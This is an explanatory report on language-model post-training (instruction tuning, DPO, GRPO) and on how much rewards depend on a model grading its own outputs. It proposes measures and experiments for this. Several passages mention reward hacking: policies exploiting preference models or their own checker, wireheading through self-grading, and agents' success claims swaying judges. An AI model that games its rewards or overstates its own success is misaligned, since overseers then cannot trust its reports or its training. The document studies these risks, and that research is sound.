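# Self-evaluation in post-training rewards: how much of the reward depends on a model judging its own output

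## How a model's output becomes a training signal

In pretraining, developers adjust a large language model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it assigns high probability to the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Post-training is any later adjustment of the weights to make the model useful. Much of it consists of having the model write answers and then making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a person's judgement, a test with a known result, or the judgement of the same model that wrote the answer. The rule that updates the weights is much the same in all three cases.

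*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what post-training changes by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives the right name and then rambles about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from the same base, answers in two sentences and stops.

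Lambert divides the methods into three groups: instruction tuning on example answers, preference training on comparisons, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Developers combine them, and the proportions have changed a lot. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, used about 10,000 instruction examples, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts.

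### Imitating a given answer

In instruction tuning the developers already have the answer they want. The data are prompts paired with responses, and each update shifts the weights so that the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs) becomes more likely to produce the response in the data. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

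$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to each token after the ones before it. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains the logarithm with a small calculation. If a model has 32,000 tokens to choose from and no leaning towards any of them, a nine-token sentence has a probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-41}$. Taking logs turns that hopeless product into a sum of nine ordinary numbers. Pretraining uses the same loss; the difference lies in the data.

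This formula contains no reward. The policy has not written anything, and any judgement went into choosing the examples. That choice can still depend on a judge. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a person or a model ranks them, and the best one goes into the training data as though an expert had supplied it. Patel objects that this procedure discards the failures, so the policy gets no signal about what to avoid.

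### Preferring one answer to another

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason researchers moved from demonstrations to comparisons, in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The older way of using such choices is to fit a preference model, a separate model that gives each response a score (much of the literature calls it a reward model). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a labeller preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends on the gap between their scores $r$:

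$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate and preserves some variety in its answers.

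The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy under the penalised objective either. A preference model fitted this way can therefore rank two answers to one question, but its scores have no fixed meaning such as "good enough".

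Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate model. They start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best policy under the drift penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that nobody can afford to compute. But $Z$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that mentions only the policy and its starting point:

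$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The pair's weight in the update depends on how badly the policy currently orders the two responses. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the formula gives each response an equal chance of being preferred, and the pair gets half its full weight. The weight shrinks as the policy separates the two in the right order and grows if it has them backwards. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

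The labels are described as human preferences, but the loss does not depend on who provides them. A language model, or the policy itself, can also choose which response is the preferred $y_w$ and which is the rejected $y_l$.

### Sampling, scoring, reinforcing

Reinforcement learning needs neither a model answer nor a pair. The policy writes an answer, something assigns the answer a number (the reward), and the update makes that answer more or less likely. The core of the method, the policy gradient, fits on one line:

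$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

$J$ is the average reward that training is meant to raise, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer $y$ more probable, the same direction instruction tuning would take if $y$ were an example in the data. The bracket before it sets the size of the step and whether the step goes along that direction or against it. We can think of the whole expression, as Patel does, as instruction tuning on the policy's own answers, with each answer multiplied by a number that may be negative.

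That weight, the reward minus a baseline $b$, is called the advantage. The baseline is roughly the reward the policy could expect on this prompt. If an answer earns 0.7 on a prompt where the policy usually earns 0.8, the advantage is −0.1 and training makes the answer rarer. Subtracting a baseline also makes the updates less noisy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second network called the critic. It caps the loss to remove the incentive to move the policy very far in one round.

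Training a critic is expensive. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training reinforces answers that score above the group's average and suppresses those that score below it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its reasoning model R1, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

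Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 apiece. As *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) sets out, with rewards of this kind the advantages depend on nothing but the fraction of the group that succeeded: a rare success counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the rewards of that group teach the policy nothing. (The standard deviation is zero as well, and *OR Else* (2026) includes the small constant in the denominator that prevents a division by zero.)

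When the reward is a judge's opinion, dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Suppose a judge marks answers out of ten and gives half the group 7.0 and the other half 7.1. GRPO turns these marks into −1 and +1, just as it would 0 and 10, so a tiny difference in opinion moves the weights as much as clear success and failure would. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, defends the normalisation because emphasising differences between answers to the same prompt keeps the learning signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. That is a good argument when the differences are real. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Patel presents in place of the original, only subtracts the mean, so marks of 7.0 and 7.1 yield advantages of −0.05 and +0.05. Under either version, a judge's uniform generosity has no effect on the advantages, because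 they depend only on how it marks each answer relative to the others in the group.

### Who supplies the assessment

None of these formulas fixes where the label or the number comes from. There are five usual suppliers.

- A person can read the answer and grade it, or choose between two. People cannot keep up with the training loop, however: the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, took 10,400 steps of 512 answers, more than five million in all. Human judgement mostly enters by way of a preference model.
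- A reference answer or a test can settle the matter by rule. A program compares the final result of a sum with the known one, or runs a piece of code against test cases.
- A preference model can stand in for the people whose choices went into it. Developers usually make one by taking the instruction-tuned model itself, adding a layer that outputs a score, and training it further on comparisons.
- Another language model can act as judge. The developers give it the question, the answer or answers and some criteria, and it writes a grade or a verdict, often with reasons. Its verdicts can serve as rewards directly, or as labels for preference training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that such judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, and to favour their own outputs.
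- The policy can assess its own answers. Pan and colleagues call this self-reward, and define it as a policy improving on feedback from itself, with no additional rules or external models. Self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades, are the plainest case; constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers in the light of written principles, is a close relation.

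The categories in this list are slightly less distinct in recipes from 2026. Lambert reports that several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, now train specialist models from a common starting point and then use them as teachers for one final model through on-policy distillation. The final model, which shares that starting point, generates the text, and the specialists provide the training signal.

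One training run can also combine several sources of reward. DeepSeek's researchers used rule-based rewards to train R1 on mathematics, code and logic. They avoided preference models for these tasks because they had found them open to reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. General helpfulness had no such rule, so they trained a preference model on 66,000 pairs of responses labeled by a language model, DeepSeek-V3. For each pair, they queried DeepSeek-V3 four times, shuffling the order of the responses to offset its position bias, then averaged its judgments and kept only the pairs with a clear gap between the responses. They used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, again because of the risk of reward hacking.

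The comparisons used to train the preference model came from DeepSeek-V3, although the name "preference model" suggests human judgments. V3 is also related to the policy, R1, because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained base. Neither fact is visible from the reward formula alone.

Developers use the policy as its own judge largely because they lack a better option. Human labels are slow and costly, and an essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, whereas the model is always available and can grade about as fast as it writes. However, the model may overlook the same mistake when grading that it overlooked when writing, and training then reinforces the mistake. Pan and colleagues rate the risk of reward hacking as high for self-reward, medium for learned reward models and low for rules, though these are ratings from a survey, not side-by-side measurements.

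## What counts as a model evaluating its own earlier output

Self-evaluation is any assessment of an output by the model that wrote it, or by an earlier or later version of that model. An external check, such as a reference answer, a unit test or a person's label, doesn't use the policy at all. A fair number of cases fall between the two, because a judge can be related to the policy without being the policy. To classify a method, we need to know which model's weights produce the assessment, what form the assessment takes, and how training uses it.

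### Whose weights

In the clearest case, a policy writes an answer and then grades it, using the same weights but a different prompt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-translation example, SSR-Zero, in which one pretrained model alternates between translating and judging.

If the grader always uses the latest weights, every update to the policy changes the grader too. Developers can avoid this by grading with a snapshot, a copy of the weights saved at one moment. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which trains models to report on their own behaviour, uses a snapshot for most of its tasks. It takes the labels that record the model's behaviour from the model before training and keeps them fixed as the weights change. The paper's justification is that the updates are small and leave much of the behaviour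 unchanged, though this presumably becomes less true the longer training runs. A snapshot still counts as "self" because the current policy was trained from it.

Models can be related because they were fine-tuned from the same base, or because they are different sizes or versions from one developer. Their assessments of each other are not self-evaluation, but the relationship can matter. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts, trained small student models on those responses, and then used the same three models to judge the students against one another. Their bias score measures how far a judge's win rate for the student associated with it exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini judged students built on Mistral-7B. It was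 19.3% when the judge and data generator had an inheritance relation (one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs), 8.9% when they were in the same series, and 2.8% when they were in the same family but different series.

That is roughly the pattern one would expect if models can be more or less closely related. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. When GPT-4o and Llama judged the Mistral students, the same-model score was −0.1%. The judges in this experiment also read only their students' text, not their own.

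*Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds a similar family preference in a fixed panel where no judge sees its own output. Controlling for likelihood, the probability the judge assigns to the text, shrinks the same-family effect from 0.299 to 0.116, which is still statistically significant. The family preference may therefore partly be a preference for text that resembles what the judge would have written.

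Any cutoff along a gradient is a bit arbitrary. Drawing it after snapshots is practical because developers can look up which weights produced a grade and where those weights came from. They would have to measure resemblance, and the result would depend on the method they used.

### What form the assessment takes

A model can evaluate its earlier output in writing, with either a verdict (a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers) or a critique that names faults. Two other forms of evaluation need no extra text about the answer. Confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave its tokens, and agreement comes from sampling the same question several times and counting how often the same answer appears.

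Yang and colleagues point out that the likelihood of a sequence, the uncertainty at each token and a confidence stated in words can rank the same answers differently. For example, a model could write that it is 90% sure of an answer even though it assigned low probability to the answer's tokens.

The probability a model assigns to an output counts as an evaluation only when it helps decide which outputs training favours. All update rules for language models contain the policy's own probabilities, so if any use of them counted, all training would be self-evaluation and the term would be useless. DPO, for example, weights each pair by how badly the policy currently orders it, but the label has already decided which output to favour, and the policy's ordering affects only the size of the step.

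### How the assessment reaches training

Suppose a policy is given a maths problem in which a shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. The policy answers that the coat now costs £80. The correct answer is £75, because the price rises to £100 and then falls by a quarter of that, which is £25. The policy's assessment of its answer can play five roles.

A model's evaluation of its own output sometimes has no role in the reward. For example, when a program compares £80 with £75 and returns 0, any opinion the policy wrote about its work doesn't affect that score.

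The evaluation can *shape the text* that training uses. Asked for a critique, the policy writes that the second 25% applies to £100, then produces a new solution ending in £75, and the developers train on the revision by imitation. Alternatively, the policy rejects the answer and the developers drop it from the data. Neither method adds a numerical score to the loss, but *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such filtering an implicit reward because it shifts the training data towards outputs that the evaluation favours. If the policy misses the mistake, the developers train on the wrong answer, £80.

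The policy can *label preferences* by comparing the £80 solution with one ending in £75 and picking the better one. Preference training then makes the chosen solution more likely relative to the other, so a wrong choice trains the policy to prefer an incorrect solution to a correct one it had already produced.

A model's judgment of its own output can *set the reward*. Suppose the policy scores the £80 solution 9 out of 10 and the £75 solution 6. In a GRPO group of just these two, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if an answer key had wrongly listed £80.

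Lastly, training can *grade the assessment for accuracy*. The policy answers £80 and says it is 90% sure. A program finds the answer wrong, and the reward is lower than if the policy had said it was 20% sure. Calling a wrong answer right therefore lowers the policy's reward, whereas it raises the reward when the policy sets that reward itself.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* belongs with the methods that grade for accuracy. Its models receive between 0 and 1 for how well a report matches the recorded behaviour, plus 0.5 for keeping to the required format. The record is a measurement of what an earlier version of the model did, rather than any opinion it gave.

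A method's name can be misleading about the model's role. Self-Rewarding Language Models have a model score several of its own answers. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers use those scores to pick the best and worst answers and train on the pairs, so the model is labelling preferences rather than supplying rewards directly.

### Hard cases

A preference model's scores are not self-evaluation, even when it is built from the same base model as the policy. The policy never had the preference model's training on comparisons, and whoever chose between the responses set the standard that the preference model applies. The reward therefore depends on human judgment if people made those choices. If the policy made them, self-evaluation took place during labelling, and the preference model only learned to reproduce it. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward for R1 is an intermediate case, because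 a model related to the policy produced the labels.

The value network in PPO (the critic) is trickier, because predicting how well an answer will turn out sounds a lot like evaluating it. The network's estimates enter the advantage through

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the network's prediction of the reward still to come, given the text so far, and $\gamma$, usually close to 1, discounts later rewards. PPO blends these terms over the rest of the answer. At one end of the blend (with no discount), the prediction serves as a plain baseline, and training suppresses an £80 answer that earns 0 whether the network expected 0.6 or 0.1. At the other end, a token in the middle of the answer, where no reward arrives, gets only the change in the prediction from before it to after it. A network that mistakes the wrong step for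 a promising one will then reinforce that step, at least for a while.

The predictions of a critic, or value network, influence the policy's weights, but they aren't self-evaluation. The critic is usually a separate network trained to predict the reward, so each wrong answer that earns 0 moves its predictions towards the external result. A policy that sets its own reward gets no such correction. Yang and colleagues separate the source of the reward from the optimiser that turns rewards into updates, and the critic is part of the optimiser.

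A majority vote is self-evaluation that sets the reward, even though a program does the counting and the policy is never asked to judge an answer. Suppose the policy answers the coat problem sixteen times, ten times with £80 and six with £75, and a program rewards the ten. Counting adds no information about prices, so whatever the reward reflects about the right answer came from the policy's own spread of answers. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) is inconsistent on this point. Its table of methods correctly marks the feedback in one voting paper as internal, but its text, which cites the same paper, puts majority voting under external rewards, as "self-generated but grounded".

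A self-check inside a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer) is self-evaluation in the ordinary sense. Suppose the policy writes £80, notes that the cut applies to £100, and finishes with £75. If the reward depends only on the final answer, neither the reward nor the rest of the training procedure uses the check's conclusion. Such checks do change the text that training reinforces, and training will make them more common if they tend to come before right answers. But if the policy had written "checked, £80 is correct" and answered £80, the reward would still have been 0.

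Self-evaluation determines part of the reward when the training code uses a model's checks of its own work. The agent in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) writes an assessment of its progress before each action. The training procedure converts these assessments into numbers, aggregates them over the whole attempt and adds the result to the environment's reward, with a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the stage of training.

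A model's self-check can also affect the reward indirectly when a judge reads the whole response, because a claim such as "I have verified this" might sway the judge. ZeroGUI, a method for training agents to operate graphical interfaces, guards against this. According to Yang and colleagues, its judge sees the instructions and screenshots of what happened but not the agent's claim to have succeeded.

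The last case is a judge from another company that also gets £80 for the coat. Its grade may be unhelpful, but this is not self-evaluation. If a shared mistake were enough, a person who made the same percentage error would count as the policy evaluating itself. Replacing the policy's own grades with this judge's would remove self-evaluation but leave the error in place, because models with separate weights can still make the same mistakes. If the other company had trained its judge on the policy's outputs, Li and colleagues would call the relation inheritance, and the training would at least be a reason to expect shared habits.

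### Where published taxonomies draw the line

Surveys group these methods into categories that only partly overlap. Pan and colleagues use the category of self-reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without reference answers. It divides rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers, and external ones. Yang and colleagues sort rewards by the evidence behind them and by how much human input they still need.

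| How the score arises | Self-evaluation? | Pan and colleagues | He and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's confidence | Yes | Self-reward | Intrinsic | Model-derived |
| Majority vote over the policy's samples | Yes | Self-reward | Intrinsic | Model-derived |
| The policy grades its own answer when prompted | Yes | Self-reward | External if checking is easier than solving; general self-rewarding methods out of scope | Human-grounded, or a boundary case |
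| A program compares the answer with a reference | No | Rule-based | Out of scope | Human supervision of each instance |

Self-reward comes closest to self-evaluation, but it covers only rewards, so it excludes a critique that only changes the training text. It is also broader in one way, because Pan and colleagues include rewards learned from labelled data. One example is a small reward model that takes as input the language model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally on the way to each token) and is trained on labels of right and wrong. This is a hybrid, because the signal comes from the language model but the labels set the standard for judging it.

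They also seem unsure how to classify the reward implicit in DPO, the log-ratio between a tuned model and its reference. They say it differs from self-reward because it derives from a reference model, but they list a method built on it among the self-rewards. When the tuned model is the policy and the reference is an earlier version of it, a score computed from the two is self-evaluation, even if people supplied the preferences used to train the policy.

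The disagreement with He and colleagues is larger. They count self-verification as external when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Their test case is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy proposes an expression, then answers a prompt asking whether the expression is correct, and that verdict becomes the reward. They have some evidence for treating this differently from confidence rewards. Self-verification led to higher accuracy on held-out puzzles than rewarding low uncertainty did. The policy began to exploit its own checker around step 200, but the accuracy of the rewards later recovered to above 0.5.

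But a puzzle that is easy to check can still be checked by the model itself. He et al. argue that external rewards are reliable because a compiler or a proof checker doesn't depend on the model's internal state. In Countdown, the model does the checking. Training with the smaller base model succeeded under one wording of the verification prompt and failed under another. The wording would not affect a program that worked out the sum.

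## How to measure the part self-evaluation plays in the reward

We can know that a reward includes self-evaluation without knowing how much it matters. Even if a developer gives the policy's own grade a 30% weight in the reward formula, that grade can have almost no effect on the outcome in some groups of answers and fully determine it in others.

Research on post-training seems to have no standard measure of how much a reward depends on self-evaluation, but educational testing has two useful terms. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024), a report on how Colorado rates its schools, distinguishes an indicator's nominal weight, the weight its designers intended, from its effective weight, its actual influence on the overall rating. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, gives an extreme example. A district bases half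 of each teacher's rating on "value-added" and half on classroom observation. If every teacher gets the same observation score, value-added accounts for all the differences between teachers' ratings, so its effective weight is 100%.

This report introduces the terms "nominal share" and "effective share" to apply this distinction to rewards. The causal effect of self-evaluation needs no new concept, because any controlled experiment estimates a causal effect.

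### Nominal share

When the reward is a weighted sum of several terms,

$$\text{nominal share} = \frac{w_S}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_S$ is the weight on the self-grade and the sum runs over the weights of all the terms. If $R = 0.7E + 0.3S$, with $E$ an external check and $S$ the self-grade, the nominal share is 30%. For preference labels, it is the fraction of pairs that the policy labels: 25% if the policy labels 20,000 pairs and people label 60,000.

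*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings. The reward gives one point for the right answer, one point for the right format, and up to one point for how often a copy of the model prefers the answer's reasoning to that of the other answers in its group. All three terms have a weight of 1, so self-evaluation's nominal share of the reward is a third.

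The nominal share is useful mainly because anyone can read it off a formula, but it depends on the scale of the scores. If the policy scores its output out of 10 instead of out of 1, and the weight drops from 0.3 to 0.03 to compensate, every reward stays the same but the nominal share falls to about 4%.

### Effective share

GRPO responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt, so a better measure looks at where those differences come from. Within one group of answers,

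$$\text{effective share} = \frac{\text{Cov}(wS, R)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

To get the covariance, we subtract the group's mean weighted self-grade from each answer's weighted self-grade, subtract the group's mean total reward from the same answer's total reward, multiply the two differences, and average the products over the group. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, proves that the variance of the total is exactly a sum of covariances between its terms in every finite group, even if the terms are not independent. The terms' effective shares therefore add up to 100%.

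The closest published result is a theorem in *MO-GRPO* (2025) that GRPO's advantages correlate more strongly with reward terms that have higher variance. In a simulation with two rewards whose variances are 1 and 5, the reward with variance 5 dominates the advantages.

Suppose the policy writes two groups of four answers, grades the answers in each group 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and trains on $R = 0.7E + 0.3S$. The external check passes two answers in the first group and all four in the second.

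| Self-grade | Check (mixed group) | Reward | Advantage | Check (all correct) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | +1.08 | 1 | 0.97 | +1.34 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.91 | 1 | 0.94 | +0.45 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.91 | +0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | −1.34 |

The self-grade's nominal share is 30% in both groups. In the mixed group, its effective share is about 5% (the covariance, 0.0064, divided by the variance, 0.134). The check alone would have produced advantages of +1 and −1, and the self-grade changes them only slightly. In the all-correct group, the check adds 0.7 to every reward and cancels out, so all the differences between rewards come from the self-grade and its effective share is 100%.

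The best and worst rewards in the all-correct group differ by only 0.09, compared with 0.79 in the mixed group. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the top answer in the all-correct group gets a larger advantage than any answer in the mixed group. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages in the all-correct group would be ±0.045 and ±0.015.

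Training also suppresses two correct answers here. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a reward mixes correctness with other terms. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diversity and presents the same arithmetic as a benefit, because the extra term lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. When the extra term is a self-grade, whether it helps or harms training depends on whether the grade tracks a real difference between the answers.

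Self-evaluation's effective share of the reward can therefore change during training even when the formula stays the same. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct answers, and self-evaluation determines more of the updates.

The effective share also depends on how one averages over groups. For a batch made of the two groups above, the mean of the two effective shares is 52%, but pooling the groups (dividing the summed covariances by the summed variances) gives 5.5%. The mean suits GRPO, which rescales every group to the same spread, while pooling suits Dr. GRPO, which leaves an all-correct group with very small advantages.

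Another difficulty is that the self-grade and the external check overlap. In the mixed group, correct answers have slightly higher self-grades on average, and the covariance formula splits the credit for this overlap equally between the two terms. The self-grade's share would be 0.8% if it got none of that credit and 8.7% if it got all of it. The equal split is a convention, since Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution to a composite's variance is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated. The share can even be negative. If the check had passed the answers graded 0.8 and 0.6 instead, it would be about −4%, because the self-grade would tend to be higher when the rest of the reward was lower.

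Self-grades that compare answers within a group, like those in AudioRSI, also complicate the measurement. Win rates within a group always have the same average, so no change in the policy can raise the average reward through them. GRPO still amplifies such a term by $K/(K-1)$ in a group of $K$ answers, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). This doubles the term for pairs and increases it by about 14% in a group of eight.

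### Causal effect

Neither share measures the effect of self-evaluation on the trained model. If the policy were a perfect judge, so that $S = E$ for every answer, the effective share would be 30%, yet deleting the self-grade would leave every GRPO advantage unchanged. Conversely, a self-grade with a 5% share might reward the same habit in every group, which could add up to a large change over thousands of updates.

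The causal effect compares trained models directly:

$$\Delta_M = \mathbb{E}\big[M(\theta_{\text{with}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(\theta_{\text{without}})\big].$$

$M$ is the property of the model we want to measure, such as its accuracy on a test. $\theta_{\text{with}}$ is the model's weights after training with self-evaluation, and $\theta_{\text{without}}$ is its weights after training with self-evaluation removed or replaced. The averages are over training runs with different random seeds.

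The policy writes an output, and a judge evaluates it. The evaluation changes the reward, which sets the direction and size of the update, and the update changes how the policy behaves later. If the policy writes its evaluation as part of the response, the text of the evaluation can also change the output directly, regardless of what happens to the score. When the judge shares the policy's current weights, each update also changes the judge that evaluates later outputs.

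The answer depends a lot on the choice of $M$. Adding the self-critique reward raised the AudioRSI model's accuracy on MMAU test-mini, a test of audio understanding, from 74.6% to 76.1%, and raised the proportion of reasoning traces with phrases that signal premise and deduction from 62.7% to 94.4%. On these figures, the self-critique changed the model's wording far more than its accuracy. Fan and colleagues note that such keyword counts measure wording, not correctness, and rise with the length of the trace.

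Under Dr. GRPO, deleting $0.3S$ from the reward usually doesn't hold all else fixed, because it changes the spread of the rewards and therefore the size of the updates. A difference between the two runs may then partly reflect smaller steps. GRPO's normalisation corrects for this.

### Four interventions

Researchers can cut the path in different places, and each cut answers a different question.

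One option is to have the policy grade its work as usual, with the same prompt and at the same length, but base the reward only on the external check. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) compares such a run with one in which the self-grade is the reward. Since the policy evaluates itself in both runs, a difference between them comes from what sets the reward. Measuring the effect of grading itself requires another run in which the policy never grades its work.

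Researchers can instead *replace the judge with an independent one of equal accuracy*. This separates the effect of the policy judging its own output from the effect of the judge's accuracy. It is probably the most informative of the four methods, and the hardest to do properly.

Equal accuracy is a slippery target, to begin with. A judge can make two kinds of error: passing wrong answers and failing right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of flawed automatic rewards, summarise a judge by

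$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the fraction of wrong answers that it passes and $\rho^-$ the fraction of right answers that it fails. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and a judge that flips a coin has a $J$ of 0. When errors are random, learning slows in proportion to $J$. But even judges with the same $J$ don't train equally good models. In one experiment on writing code, the model scored 20.8 with a clean reward. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good code and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad code.

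A judge's accuracy also changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's mistakes but only 17% of a stronger model's. Two judges that are equally accurate at the start may differ widely by the end, so researchers need to match their accuracy on the policy's own outputs and keep checking it as training continues.

Independent judges are also hard to find. In another study in the survey, nine frontier models acting as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. If an outside judge shares the policy's blind spots, swapping it in will understate how much an independent judge would change the reward.

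A third option is to *freeze the judge*, so that updates to the policy no longer change it. Comparing a frozen copy of the policy with a judge that is updated along with the policy measures the effect of the judge's changes but reveals little about self-evaluation itself.

Fan and colleagues come close to running this test. Their critic is a snapshot of the policy, which they normally replace every 200 steps unless the policy's accuracy has dropped. Accuracy was 76.1% with that schedule, 76.0% with refreshes every 500 steps, 75.1% with refreshes every 1,000, and 74.6% with refreshes every 50, which is no better than with no self-critique. With a frozen external judge, accuracy was 75.1%. That judge was a different model trained from the same base, so the comparison changes both which model judges and whether the judge is updated.

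These gaps are small. Fan and colleagues trained each version once, and an accuracy of about 76% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing every version on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the order of the versions could easily change in a second set of runs.

Finally, researchers can *shuffle the scores among the answers* to each prompt. In the all-correct group, the self-grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would be reassigned at random. The advantages are still ±1.34 and ±0.45, so training pushes just as hard as before, but the direction no longer depends on the policy's judgement. If the model improves as much with shuffled grades as with real ones, the content of the grades did not cause the improvement. The shuffling has to happen within each group, because swapping grades between prompts would change the spread within groups and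 might pass on information about which prompts are easy.

### Judge skill, compute and prompting

Comparing a policy that judges itself with one that has a stronger outside judge mostly measures the difference in judging skill. In one study described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If the self-judge falls in the lower range and the outside judge in the upper one, the comparison shows only that better judges help. Accuracy is a loose predictor of training results, since the survey also describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

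Self-evaluation also uses compute that an outcome-only run doesn't need. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgements per prompt, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In a setup like AudioRSI's, these judgements can affect the weights only through the scores, so the extra compute doesn't bias the estimate of the scores' effect. But that compute might have been used for longer training or larger groups. A developer deciding whether to adopt self-evaluation should therefore compare it with an outcome-only run that uses the same compute, while a researcher measuring what the self-grades contribute should instead keep the number of updates and samples fixed.

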